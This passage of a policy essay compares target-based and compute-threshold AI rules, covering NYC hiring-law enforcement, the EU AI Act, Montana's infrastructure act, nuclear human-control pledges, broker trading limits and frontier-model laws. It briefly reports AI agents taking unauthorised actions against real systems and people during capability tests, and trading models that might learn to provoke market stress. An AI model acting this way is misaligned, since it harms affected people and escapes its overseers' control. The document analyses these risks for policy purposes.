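The New York State Comptroller audited the city's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025, as DCI Consulting recounts in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The comptroller's report, published in December 2025, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the criticisms included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to the website AI Audits USA, city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance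 at the same companies.

The comptroller's findings partly resolve the uncertainty in the earlier study. The auditors found so many apparent problems among 32 companies that lawful exemptions probably don't explain all of the employers' silence. But the auditors found potential violations that have not been proven, and it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the definition and how much to weak enforcement. A better definition would have achieved little without better inspectors, who would still have had to accept an employer's 30% weighting under the current definition if it was real. The city has promised to enforce the law more actively.

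### The nominal human sign-off

If a rule applies only to automated decisions, companies may try to avoid it by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends. Suppose a bank employee has to review 300 automated refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves 90 seconds for each. If the employee overturns three, the software has determined 99% of the results, but the bank can say that a human made every decision.

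It is reasonable to argue that human involvement should count. A doctor who considers a risk score along with a patient's symptoms and history is doing something different from a website that refuses loans automatically, and a law that treated them alike would discourage useful tools. But the phrase "a human makes the final decision" describes both the doctor and the bank employee.

The laws treat a human reviewer quite differently:

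| Law | When it applies | Can a human sign-off avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects a person | Often, though not if a lender draws strongly on an agency's automated score |
| New York City | The output is the only or most significant criterion, or overrides a human | Yes, if the employer gives something else more weight |
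| Colorado, 2026 | The output materially influences a consequential decision | Probably not, if the reviewer mostly follows the output |
| AI Act, Annex III | The provider intends the system for a listed use | No |

Colorado addresses this by lowering the level of influence at which its law applies. The law can then cover decisions that an employee merely signs off on, because a recommendation that the employee follows 99% of the time has surely influenced the result. But the law's word "materially" is vague, and somebody has to show what the employee would have decided without the software. Setting the level very low would also bring back the problem with the Texas bill, which might have covered an employer for posting a vacancy on social media.

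The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, not by whether it decides or only recommends. A tool for ranking job applicants is high-risk either way, so adding a human reviewer does not change its classification. This seems the better approach for systems with one obvious use. However, it shifts the argument to how the provider describes the product. The system's influence on decisions also still matters under Article 6(3), but only for systems that do not profile people.

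The AI Act also requires that human overseers be able to override the system and be aware of the tendency to trust its output too much. Its strictest oversight rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although there are exceptions for policing and border control. Requiring separate checks makes it harder for one person to approve everything by habit, though both reviewers can still be careless.

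A regulator could test whether reviewers do their job by putting files with known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch. The rate at which reviewers overturn the software is not enough to tell, because a rate of 1% could mean that they approve almost everything automatically or that the software is right 99% of the time. Putting known errors in the queue would be a function test for the reviewer, similar to testing what weight sets off a mine, and it would be much harder to satisfy with a job title and a signature.

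Most of these approaches have no track record yet. Colorado's law has not taken effect, and the AI Act's oversight duties are a year away. The SCHUFA ruling is older, but it settles only which decisions Article 22 covers. It does not show whether lenders now treat people with low scores differently. New York's law has produced results, but it uses the definition that is easiest to avoid.

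## How do rules limit AI that acts on critical infrastructure, nuclear weapons and financial systems?

Software that acts on a machine has to send commands through a connection, such as the link between a control room and a pump or between a broker and a stock exchange. Whoever owns the connection can check a command and refuse it, whereas it is often hard to tell how closely a recruiter followed a hiring tool. Financial regulators have used this kind of check for more than a decade, but most rules on AI in infrastructure make little use of it.

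### Safety components in the AI Act

Point 2 of Annex III to the EU's AI Act lists AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing on the draft guidelines, says a system qualifies only if it is a safety component, works in one of the listed areas, and is used by a "critical entity" that a government has designated under a separate directive on resilience. A system used by a power station is therefore not automatically high-risk.

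Because of the designation condition, the same software can be high-risk at a large city's waterworks and unregulated at a small rural supplier. This difference is defensible because a failure in the city would harm far more people, but the rural customers could be poisoned just as badly. The provider also has to classify the system before selling it, yet customers do not have to reveal that they are critical entities. They can instead ask for high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents, and a provider who receives no such request may not know that the rules apply.

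A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It doesn't have to control anything, and software that controls a great deal may fall outside if its job is to save money or energy. The European Commission gives these examples, among others:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Adjusting traffic lights in response to traffic | Analysing traffic flow without triggering any change |
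| Translating between a control centre and drivers | Forecasting imbalances on the electricity grid |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdown | Detecting anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Monitoring a grid's computer networks for intruders |

Some of these examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission accepts that a bad forecast of grid imbalances could affect stability and lead to malfunctions in the electricity supply, but it excludes the forecasting tool because it sees no direct link to the harm. A mistranslation also does no harm until a driver acts on it. The two anomaly detectors are even harder to tell apart, since a system that supports shutdown decisions presumably has a human operator too. The final guidelines may resolve this.

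The exclusion of efficiency software makes more sense. In the Commission's example of a tool that forecasts energy demand, other systems handle the core safety functions, so they should catch a bad result. Engineers have long kept safety systems separate from ordinary controls for this reason. The exclusion depends on that separation, so a company that lets one AI run both would need to reassess the AI's classification.

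The provider has the same duties as for other high-risk systems, including making the system resistant to attack. The plant operator must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it becomes dangerous. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report the disruption within two days of learning of it.

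The delay until December 2027 and the concession for older systems apply here too. The concession matters more than it does for hiring software, because plants often run the same control equipment for decades.

The 2026 amendments to the act narrowed the concept of a safety component, as the European Parliament notes in its summary. This may not affect the infrastructure list, because Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* connects the change with a new Article 6(1a), which takes effect in August 2028, and Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products such as machinery.

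### Montana's duty to write a policy

Montana has a much shorter rule, in a law that mainly protects computing from regulation. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires state restrictions on the private use of computational resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest if they infringe people's rights to property and free expression. A state limit on training compute might well have to pass that test. Yet the same legislators accepted a duty based on what an AI acts upon, which is a small piece of evidence that target-based rules can attract people who dislike capability-based ones.

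The duty applies when a "critical artificial intelligence system" wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility. Whoever uses the system must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan written for federal regulators also counts. The act requires the policy "after deploying the system" but sets no deadline, provides no penalty and gives no official the job of reading it.

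The Montana Legislature first considered a considerably stronger bill. It would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a plan every year for running the facility without the AI. Legislators removed both requirements before the governor signed the act in April 2025. Unlike a written policy, which is useful only if someone follows it, a working off switch would have been useful whatever kind of AI controlled the facility.

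The act is fairly clear about which facilities it covers. It uses a list from the state's trespass law, Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), which sets out 22 kinds of facility, including dams, water treatment plants, steelworks with electric arc furnaces, trucking terminals and prisons.

The act is much less clear about what counts as control. An AI system is "critical" only if it is designed and deployed to make a "consequential decision", or is a substantial factor in making one. The act never defines "consequential decision". In Colorado's law, the term covers decisions about people's jobs, loans and housing. At a power station, most of what a control system does falls somewhere between disconnecting a city, which is presumably consequential, and adjusting a cooling fan, which presumably isn't.

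The act also has wide exemptions. It excludes cybersecurity software and four kinds of minor task that closely resemble those in Article 6(3) of the AI Act. It also excludes technology that communicates in natural language to give users information or recommendations, provided an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. A chatbot that recommends a dose of chlorine for an operator to type in is arguably exempt, even if the operator has followed every recommendation for a year.

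### Guidance for plants and a norm for states

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives operators more practical advice than either law. Nine cyber and security agencies from seven countries published it, led by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or changes physical processes, such as the controllers that run pumps and turbines.

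The guidance is voluntary. It advises operators to learn how AI can fail, consider whether they need it, set up governance and testing, keep humans overseeing it, and make sure it fails safely. The agencies think large language models in particular almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings.

They also recommend ways to send data from the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI standing access to that network. This is probably the most useful advice in the document. A model that receives pressure readings but has no route to the valves cannot open one, however capable it is, and an engineer can confirm this by inspecting the network. But the plant loses any benefit of letting the AI act directly, and a person may still carry out a bad recommendation.

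These rules and recommendations apply only to companies that use AI in their own plants. A 2015 United Nations norm addresses foreign governments that use AI to attack a plant. Experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public.

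The norm protects the object against any tool, so it applies equally whether a government uses a virus written by human programmers or an AI agent that finds its own way into the network. It therefore did not need amending when AI became good at finding software flaws. It also avoids arguments over what counts as AI, a safety component or a consequential decision. However, it does not cover accidents, such as a utility poisoning its own customers because it used a badly trained model.

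The norm is also voluntary, and each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. The General Assembly called on governments to follow the experts' report on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Even after a violation, other governments can cite the norm when they condemn or punish the attack. But a regulator enforces, or could enforce, a duty on a plant operator, and no equivalent body enforces this norm.

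### The decision to use nuclear weapons

The narrowest target-based rule covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Their statement does not restrict AI elsewhere in a nuclear force, including in intelligence analysis, war planning and the systems that warn of an attack.

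The promise probably required no concession, because neither leader wanted to give up the decision anyway, but it can still be useful. A government that suspected its rival of automating its launch decisions might feel pressure to do the same, and the promise makes that suspicion a little less likely.

A more serious problem is that a president warned of incoming missiles may have only a few minutes to respond. If an AI system has interpreted the satellite data, the president still makes the decision but has almost no way to check that interpretation. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system contained nothing that people would now call AI. Petrov doubted the warning partly because it showed so few missiles, but an officer might not be as ready to doubt a system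 that had been right for years.

American policy is broader than the statement with China. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom and France made a similar commitment that year. The word "informing" extends the rule to at least some warning and intelligence systems. That seems right, but it makes the boundary much harder to find, because someone has to decide which of the many computers between a satellite and the president are critical.

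Congress has done less than some of its members proposed to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced a bill to deny federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It did not pass in that Congress. In December 2024, legislators instead put a statement of policy into the annual defence act, saying that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human action. A funding ban would have been easier to enforce because auditors can trace spending.

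The UN General Assembly adopted nonbinding resolutions on military AI in December 2024 and, a year later, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against the later resolution, even though US policy already required human control. Nuclear-armed states apparently find it easier to adopt this requirement themselves than to accept it from other governments.

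Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen that November. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces the written list of outcomes from the September talks. The list includes a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but nothing about AI and nuclear weapons.

In Shenzhen the two presidents also met Vladimir Putin, and the three agreed to a short declaration on 19 November. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) repeats the old principle that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In it the three leaders promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they do not mention AI.

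The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that advanced AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

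The previous day's written declaration does not contain this agreement. Stan reported in *‘Always under human control’* (2026) that China's account of the September talks had used the phrase "always under human control". That is a general principle about AI and doesn't single out military decisions. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

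Taken literally, Bessent's version is much broader than the 2024 statement, because it covers every military decision that uses AI. But being "involved" is weaker than being in control, and it is unclear whether the limit on autonomy applies to actions that aren't "major". A nuclear launch would certainly be major, so both versions cover the most important case. For everything else, the 2024 statement is more useful, because each government can quote it to the other.

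### A limit at the broker's gateway

Stock market regulators had to deal with fast automated decisions well before the recent advances in AI. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this in 2010 with its *market access rule*, Rule 15c3-5.

Under the rule, a broker with access to an exchange must check orders before they reach it. Its systems must block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so that a customer's trading software cannot raise its own limit. The broker must review the checks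 regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

The rule applies equally to a person with a keyboard, a simple formula and the most advanced AI model. A broker can enforce it without knowing which one sent the order.

The Knight Capital case shows how much such a limit can do. Knight was one of the largest traders of American shares. In the summer of 2012 it installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of them. The new software reused an old setting. On the eighth server, which still had the old software, that setting switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was designed to send orders until a counter showed that it had bought or sold enough shares, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter.

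On the morning of 1 August, Knight received 212 small customer orders that the eighth server handled this way, sending out millions of orders in response. At one point the staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that had been working properly. In about 45 minutes Knight made over four million trades in 154 stocks. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. Closing these positions cost the company more than $460 million.

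The account where these trades accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but nobody had connected it to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. If the limit had blocked further orders then, and Knight had lost the same proportion of the positions' value as it actually did, the mistake would have cost roughly $140,000. That estimate would have to be far too low to change the conclusion that enforcing the limit would have prevented most of the loss.

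The market access rule was already in force that morning, and in 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it, in the first case of its kind. The episode is good evidence that trading limits are useful but weaker evidence that a rule requiring them works, since Knight was supposed to have working limits and didn't. The SEC also found that Knight didn't compare the orders leaving its system with those entering it. That check would have caught the problem even if nobody knew what Power Peg was.

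The European Union requires similar limits and adds a *kill function*. Since 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm has had to be able to immediately cancel all its outstanding orders on every exchange where it trades. Exchanges must also be able to cancel a member's orders. Firms must limit how many times a strategy can repeat, and once it reaches that limit, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Knight's 212 orders would have quickly reached such a limit.

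A kill function cannot reverse completed trades, and somebody has to decide to use it. At Knight Capital, staff spent most of the 45 minutes of faulty trading trying to find the fault. For fast systems, an automatic limit is therefore more useful than a kill function.

Banks also use models that never send an order to an exchange, such as those that estimate loan losses or score borrowers' credit. The output of these models doesn't pass through a single gateway where somebody could check it, so supervisors examine the models themselves. In the United States, this approach goes back to guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. It asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people who did not build a model test whether it was sound, and compare each model's predictions with actual outcomes. The guidance called this kind of review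 "effective challenge", and it required reviewers with enough expertise and authority to get a model changed.

This form of control requires much more knowledge than a trading limit does. A reviewer can examine the assumptions in a formula for loan losses, but may learn very little about how a language model from an outside supplier reaches its answers. The reviewer can still test the model's results, and for some uses that may be enough. But loans take time to go bad, so a bank could rely on a poor model for years before the results showed that it was poor.

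### When every firm stays within its limit

A limit on each firm cannot stop many firms from doing the same thing at once. Suppose 50 funds each have a daily selling limit of $100 million, and all of them use the same AI model to judge risk. If the model misinterprets a news story and recommends selling, the funds could together sell $5 billion of shares in one morning, and their brokers' systems would detect no breach because each fund would be within its own limit.

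In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risks in the same way, and that AI could push firms towards similar positions, which they would all try to sell in a crisis. The committee also considered the possibility that trading models might learn that they make more money when markets are under stress, and act to make stress more likely. A limit on order size would do little to prevent this if each order looked normal.

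The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, reported in October 2025 that many financial institutions depend on the same few suppliers of AI models, specialised chips and cloud computing. It found that authorities' monitoring of this dependence was at an early stage. If regulators don't know which banks use which model, they can't tell how many banks would be wrong at the same time.

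This problem is older than current AI. In August 2007 a number of hedge funds with similar mathematical strategies lost heavily within days, apparently because one or more of them sold and pushed down the prices of what the others held. A few popular AI models could make such episodes larger, and it would be hard to know this in advance. Funds that share a model won't necessarily make the same trades, though, since they have different clients, data and instructions.

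Exchanges do have one control that covers the whole market. American exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. At 20%, they close for the day. These *circuit breakers* also work without anyone knowing why prices are falling. They are crude, because they stop everyone from trading and take effect only after much of the damage has happened, but they give people time to check what their software is doing.

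### What a gatekeeper can enforce

In each of these fields, someone stands between the AI and its target: a plant operator, a president and the officers who carry out a launch order, or a broker. Relying on these gatekeepers is attractive because they can judge an action without understanding what produced it.

| | How clear is the boundary? | Who guards it? | Can they do so without knowing what AI is involved? |
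|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Clear for the facility, unclear for "safety component" and "control" | The plant operator | Yes for blocking a dangerous command, no for most of the legal duties |
| Nuclear weapons | Clear for the decision to launch, unclear for the information behind it | The head of state and the military chain of command | Yes for the launch order, no for warnings and advice |
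| Finance | Clear for an order to buy or sell | Brokers and exchanges | Yes for one firm's orders, no for similar behaviour across firms |

In February 2021, someone used the control software at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, to raise the setting for lye in the water from 100 parts per million to 11,100. An operator noticed and immediately changed it back. Officials at first blamed a hacker, but a former city manager later said it had probably been an employee's mistake. A pump that could not deliver more than, say, 200 parts per million would have prevented the danger whether the change came from a hacker, an employee or an AI agent. The same limit would apply to a small valve-control model that falls below every capability threshold and to the largest general-purpose model.

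Neither the AI Act nor Montana's law requires a limit of this kind specifically for AI, though other safety rules may. The AI Act instead requires the people who build and run the system to document, test and oversee it. These duties can catch problems that a fixed limit would miss, such as an AI that slowly wears out a turbine while every command stays within the normal range. But they require skilled staff, and a small utility may have nobody who can judge a provider's documentation. Especially for these utilities, regulators would probably do more good by first requiring hard limits on dangerous commands and a way to run the plant by hand, much as Montana's original bill would have done.

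A gatekeeper has to know which commands to refuse, however, and this is easier in some systems than in others. Too much lye in drinking water is always dangerous, and a broker can reasonably set a limit on how much a customer may lose. But on an electricity grid, the same command to open a circuit breaker and cut off a district may be an attack or the only way to prevent a wider blackout. To tell which it is, the operator needs accurate information about the rest of the grid, which may come from another AI.

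## What do capability thresholds catch that target-based rules miss?

A limit on a pump or a trading account protects only that system, and some AI work is dangerous long before anyone sends a command to such a system. A model that helps someone plan a biological weapon, or finds a weakness in an encryption method, may produce only text. Capability-based rules are mainly meant for models like these. They apply once a model reaches a certain level of ability, which most of these laws presume from the amount of compute used to train it.

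### How to count training compute

A language model learns from text that software has split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each token, and the software then adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its predictions. For every token, each parameter accounts for about two operations in the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more in the adjustment. This gives a common approximation:

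training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so this model is just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count in the calculation.

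Developers choose both numbers before training starts, so they know roughly how much compute a model will use. They can also estimate this from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, training the example model would take 1,000 chips about 48 weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

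It is less clear which training to include. The AI Act's preamble counts everything that improves the model before release, including *fine-tuning*, the smaller rounds of training that follow the main run. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because other companies may fine-tune the same model many times and would have to recalculate its compute each time. They found that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to a model's compute. The largest increase they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. Adding 14% to the example model's compute gives 1.03 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold, so including fine-tuning can change whether the law presumes systemic risk.

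Fine-tuning and similar improvements can also raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler prefer to account for these gains when setting the threshold and testing the finished model. That was reasonable in 2024, but leaving out later training is harder to defend now that developers put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the software rewards success.

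### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold can also depend on tests. Several developers publish safety frameworks that define levels of dangerous ability and the company's response to each. To find a model's level in cybersecurity, for example, testers might give it tools and ask it to break into a practice network. For biological weapons, they might measure *human uplift*, the difference between how far novices get with the model's help and without it.

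In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework reserved that level for models that could, for instance, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Although the test covered the whole model, the restriction covered only some of its abilities. OpenAI still planned to release Astra broadly, but at first only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities.

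Tests measure danger more directly than compute does. Compute predicts how well a model predicts text, which predicts its abilities, which predict the risk. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each of these links is imperfect. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a developer that needs to protect a model from theft during training has to decide on security before it has any test results. A compute estimate is useful for that decision.

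### What thresholds add

Capability-based rules can apply before anyone has chosen a target, and some harm happens that early. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. Target-based rules fit these cases badly because the testers had not meant the agents to act on those targets, so a duty to secure the test environment would fit better.

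Capability thresholds also don't require a complete list of targets. Suppose a legislature lists hospitals, power stations and banks. A model that explains how to make a pathogen more contagious acts on none of them, and the person who later releases the pathogen may not use AI to do it. The legislature could add pathogens to the list, but it would have to anticipate that risk and every new one after it.

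The burden also falls on fairly few companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming an optimistic price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Most start-ups and university groups spend less than that on a single run. But the computation a dollar buys had been doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies.

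### Small models and better methods

The most common objection to compute thresholds is that small models, such as a water plant's valve controller, can also do serious harm. Wang and colleagues give bots that spread misinformation as another example. Heim and Koessler agree and think most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would address discrimination in hiring or education through rules on those uses, and privacy and copyright through rules for all general-purpose models. The objection therefore applies to a law that relies only on compute, which neither Heim nor Koessler supports.

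A small model that specialises in biology is a harder case, because it could pose the kind of catastrophic risk that thresholds are meant to catch. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 tried to deal with this by requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but setting the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The idea still seems good, although a separate threshold for biology partly gives up the advantage of not having to list dangers in advance.

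Compute becomes a weaker proxy for capability as training methods improve, because a later model can match an earlier one with less compute. Wang and colleagues compare this with European rules on genetically modified crops, which covered a particular way of altering DNA. Seed companies instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, producing crops with similar traits that the rules did not cover. An AI developer might likewise look for a training method that keeps its model under the threshold.

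Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who cuts compute to evade the rule, using the same method, also gets a weaker model, so evasion removes some of the danger. But this doesn't help once better methods have spread. If a model was dangerous at 10²⁵ operations, an equally capable one built with 10²⁴ is probably still dangerous, unless society has become better at defending itself. Better methods are therefore a reason to lower the threshold, but regulators can't just lower it on a schedule, because better defenses and evidence that existing models are harmless would be reasons to raise it.

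Tests also have problems. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI in the places they studied, and 90 of these allow or require self-assessment. Most provisions that name a kind of test don't say what would count as passing. Only two mention human uplift. Wang and colleagues doubt that tests of a general-purpose model can predict much about its real use, since fine-tuning and even the wording of a request can change how it behaves.

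Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, advise governments on how to prevent a loss of control of AI. Because researchers understand too little about which abilities would lead to such a loss, they recommend starting with where an AI system is deployed, what tools it has and what it has permission to do. This is close to a target-based approach, applied to a danger that people usually associate with capability. But Stix and colleagues also expect companies and governments to have growing reasons to give AI wider access, so limits on access may be under the most pressure when models are most capable.

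### From a veto to three current laws

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before using such a model commercially or releasing it, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties. The developer would also have needed a way to shut the model down.

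Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and so applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions.

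The second objection is essentially an argument for target-based rules. It is a good reason to regulate high-risk settings but a weaker reason to leave the model itself unregulated, because a model's ability to help with a biological weapon doesn't depend on how most customers use it. Wang and colleagues make a more precise criticism of the bill, arguing that a developer cannot properly assess harm without knowing how people and organisations will use the model.

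That month Newsom also asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advised legislators to decide first what a policy should achieve, and to be ready to replace a threshold's metric as well as its number.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It kept the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, even though a fixed threshold still misses the small models he had worried about. It differs mainly in the duties it imposes. Companies above the threshold must publish certain information and report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Because of the revenue test, the law partly regulates the company instead of the model, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended.

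This fits Heim and Koessler's suggestion that rules based on a crude proxy should demand less than rules based on a precise one. If a threshold wrongly includes a harmless model, publishing a safety plan burdens the developer much less than delaying the release would.

| Law | Compute threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
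| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents, with further duties for large companies |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents, within 72 hours in most cases |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties start in January 2027. The example model would be below all three thresholds. In the EU, however, a model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can argue that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

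### A first filter or a last resort

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter. Regulators would pay attention to models above the compute threshold, which would also be tested more carefully, and the results would determine which safeguards each model needs. A developer could drop any precautions the tests showed to be unnecessary. Heim and Koessler compare this with American environmental rules, under which officials assess a site closely only if some contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

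Wang and colleagues, who accept technical triggers only as a last resort, would look at every step between a harmful idea and the harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment, skill and time as well as information. Governments can therefore screen orders for dangerous genetic material or license laboratories, no matter which model gave the advice.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should be close to where the harm would occur, because a model often lacks the information to recognise misuse. A request for a persuasive email to a company's staff could come from the personnel department or from a fraudster, and the text might be identical. An email provider that can see the sender's address and the links in the message is better able to tell the two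 apart.

This argument is convincing for fraud, where defenders get many chances to learn and a single failure does limited damage. It is less convincing for a pandemic, which a single failure could be enough to cause. Local defences may also depend on difficulties that AI removes. Wang and colleagues describe how AI might find a way to make a weapon from materials that nobody controls, or combine steps that used to need separate experts. Someone has to test models for these abilities to know whether the existing defences still work.

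The three positions are therefore closer than their slogans make them sound. None of these authors wants compute to determine most AI rules. They disagree mostly about how much regulators should ask of a developer before anyone has shown how its model would cause harm. For catastrophic risks, Heim and Koessler seem to have the better approach, because notifying a regulator and running tests are small burdens compared with a catastrophe.

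### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

Legislators outside the United States and China have mostly restricted uses. Schwab and colleagues studied rules relevant to general-purpose AI in 19 countries and the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026, including guidance and unpassed bills as well as laws. Among 127 prohibitions, they counted:

- 90 on a use, such as a particular application or setting
- 24 on a capability, whatever anyone uses it for
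- 13 on a harmful outcome, whatever the designer intended

A "use" is broader than a target, but the two overlap a great deal. For example, many of the EU's prohibitions protect people from particular kinds of AI decision or surveillance.

The prohibitions cluster in areas where legislators could already act through criminal law, online safety rules or some other legal tradition. Almost all of those in the EU, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Taiwan concern manipulation, children's safety or human rights. Across all twenty jurisdictions, the researchers found only one prohibition concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities or on AI autonomously controlling critical infrastructure. The study excluded military and national security rules, which may restrict some of these uses.

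These findings don't show that rules on uses work better than rules on capabilities. The countries in the sample have no frontier developer, so they have little direct power over how companies build the most capable models. About half of the prohibitions on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities, but a ban that extends an existing criminal law is also much easier to pass. The study is better evidence of a gap in coverage, since legislators will tend to miss dangers that no law covered before if they mainly extend existing laws, including several of the gravest AI risks.

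Existing capability bans do not cover what target-based rules miss either. Most are in guidance or ethics principles, and none of the 127 prohibitions defines the level of ability at which it takes effect.

### Two models withdrawn for everyone

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models it had released only days earlier. The department cited urgent security concerns. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort users by nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers.

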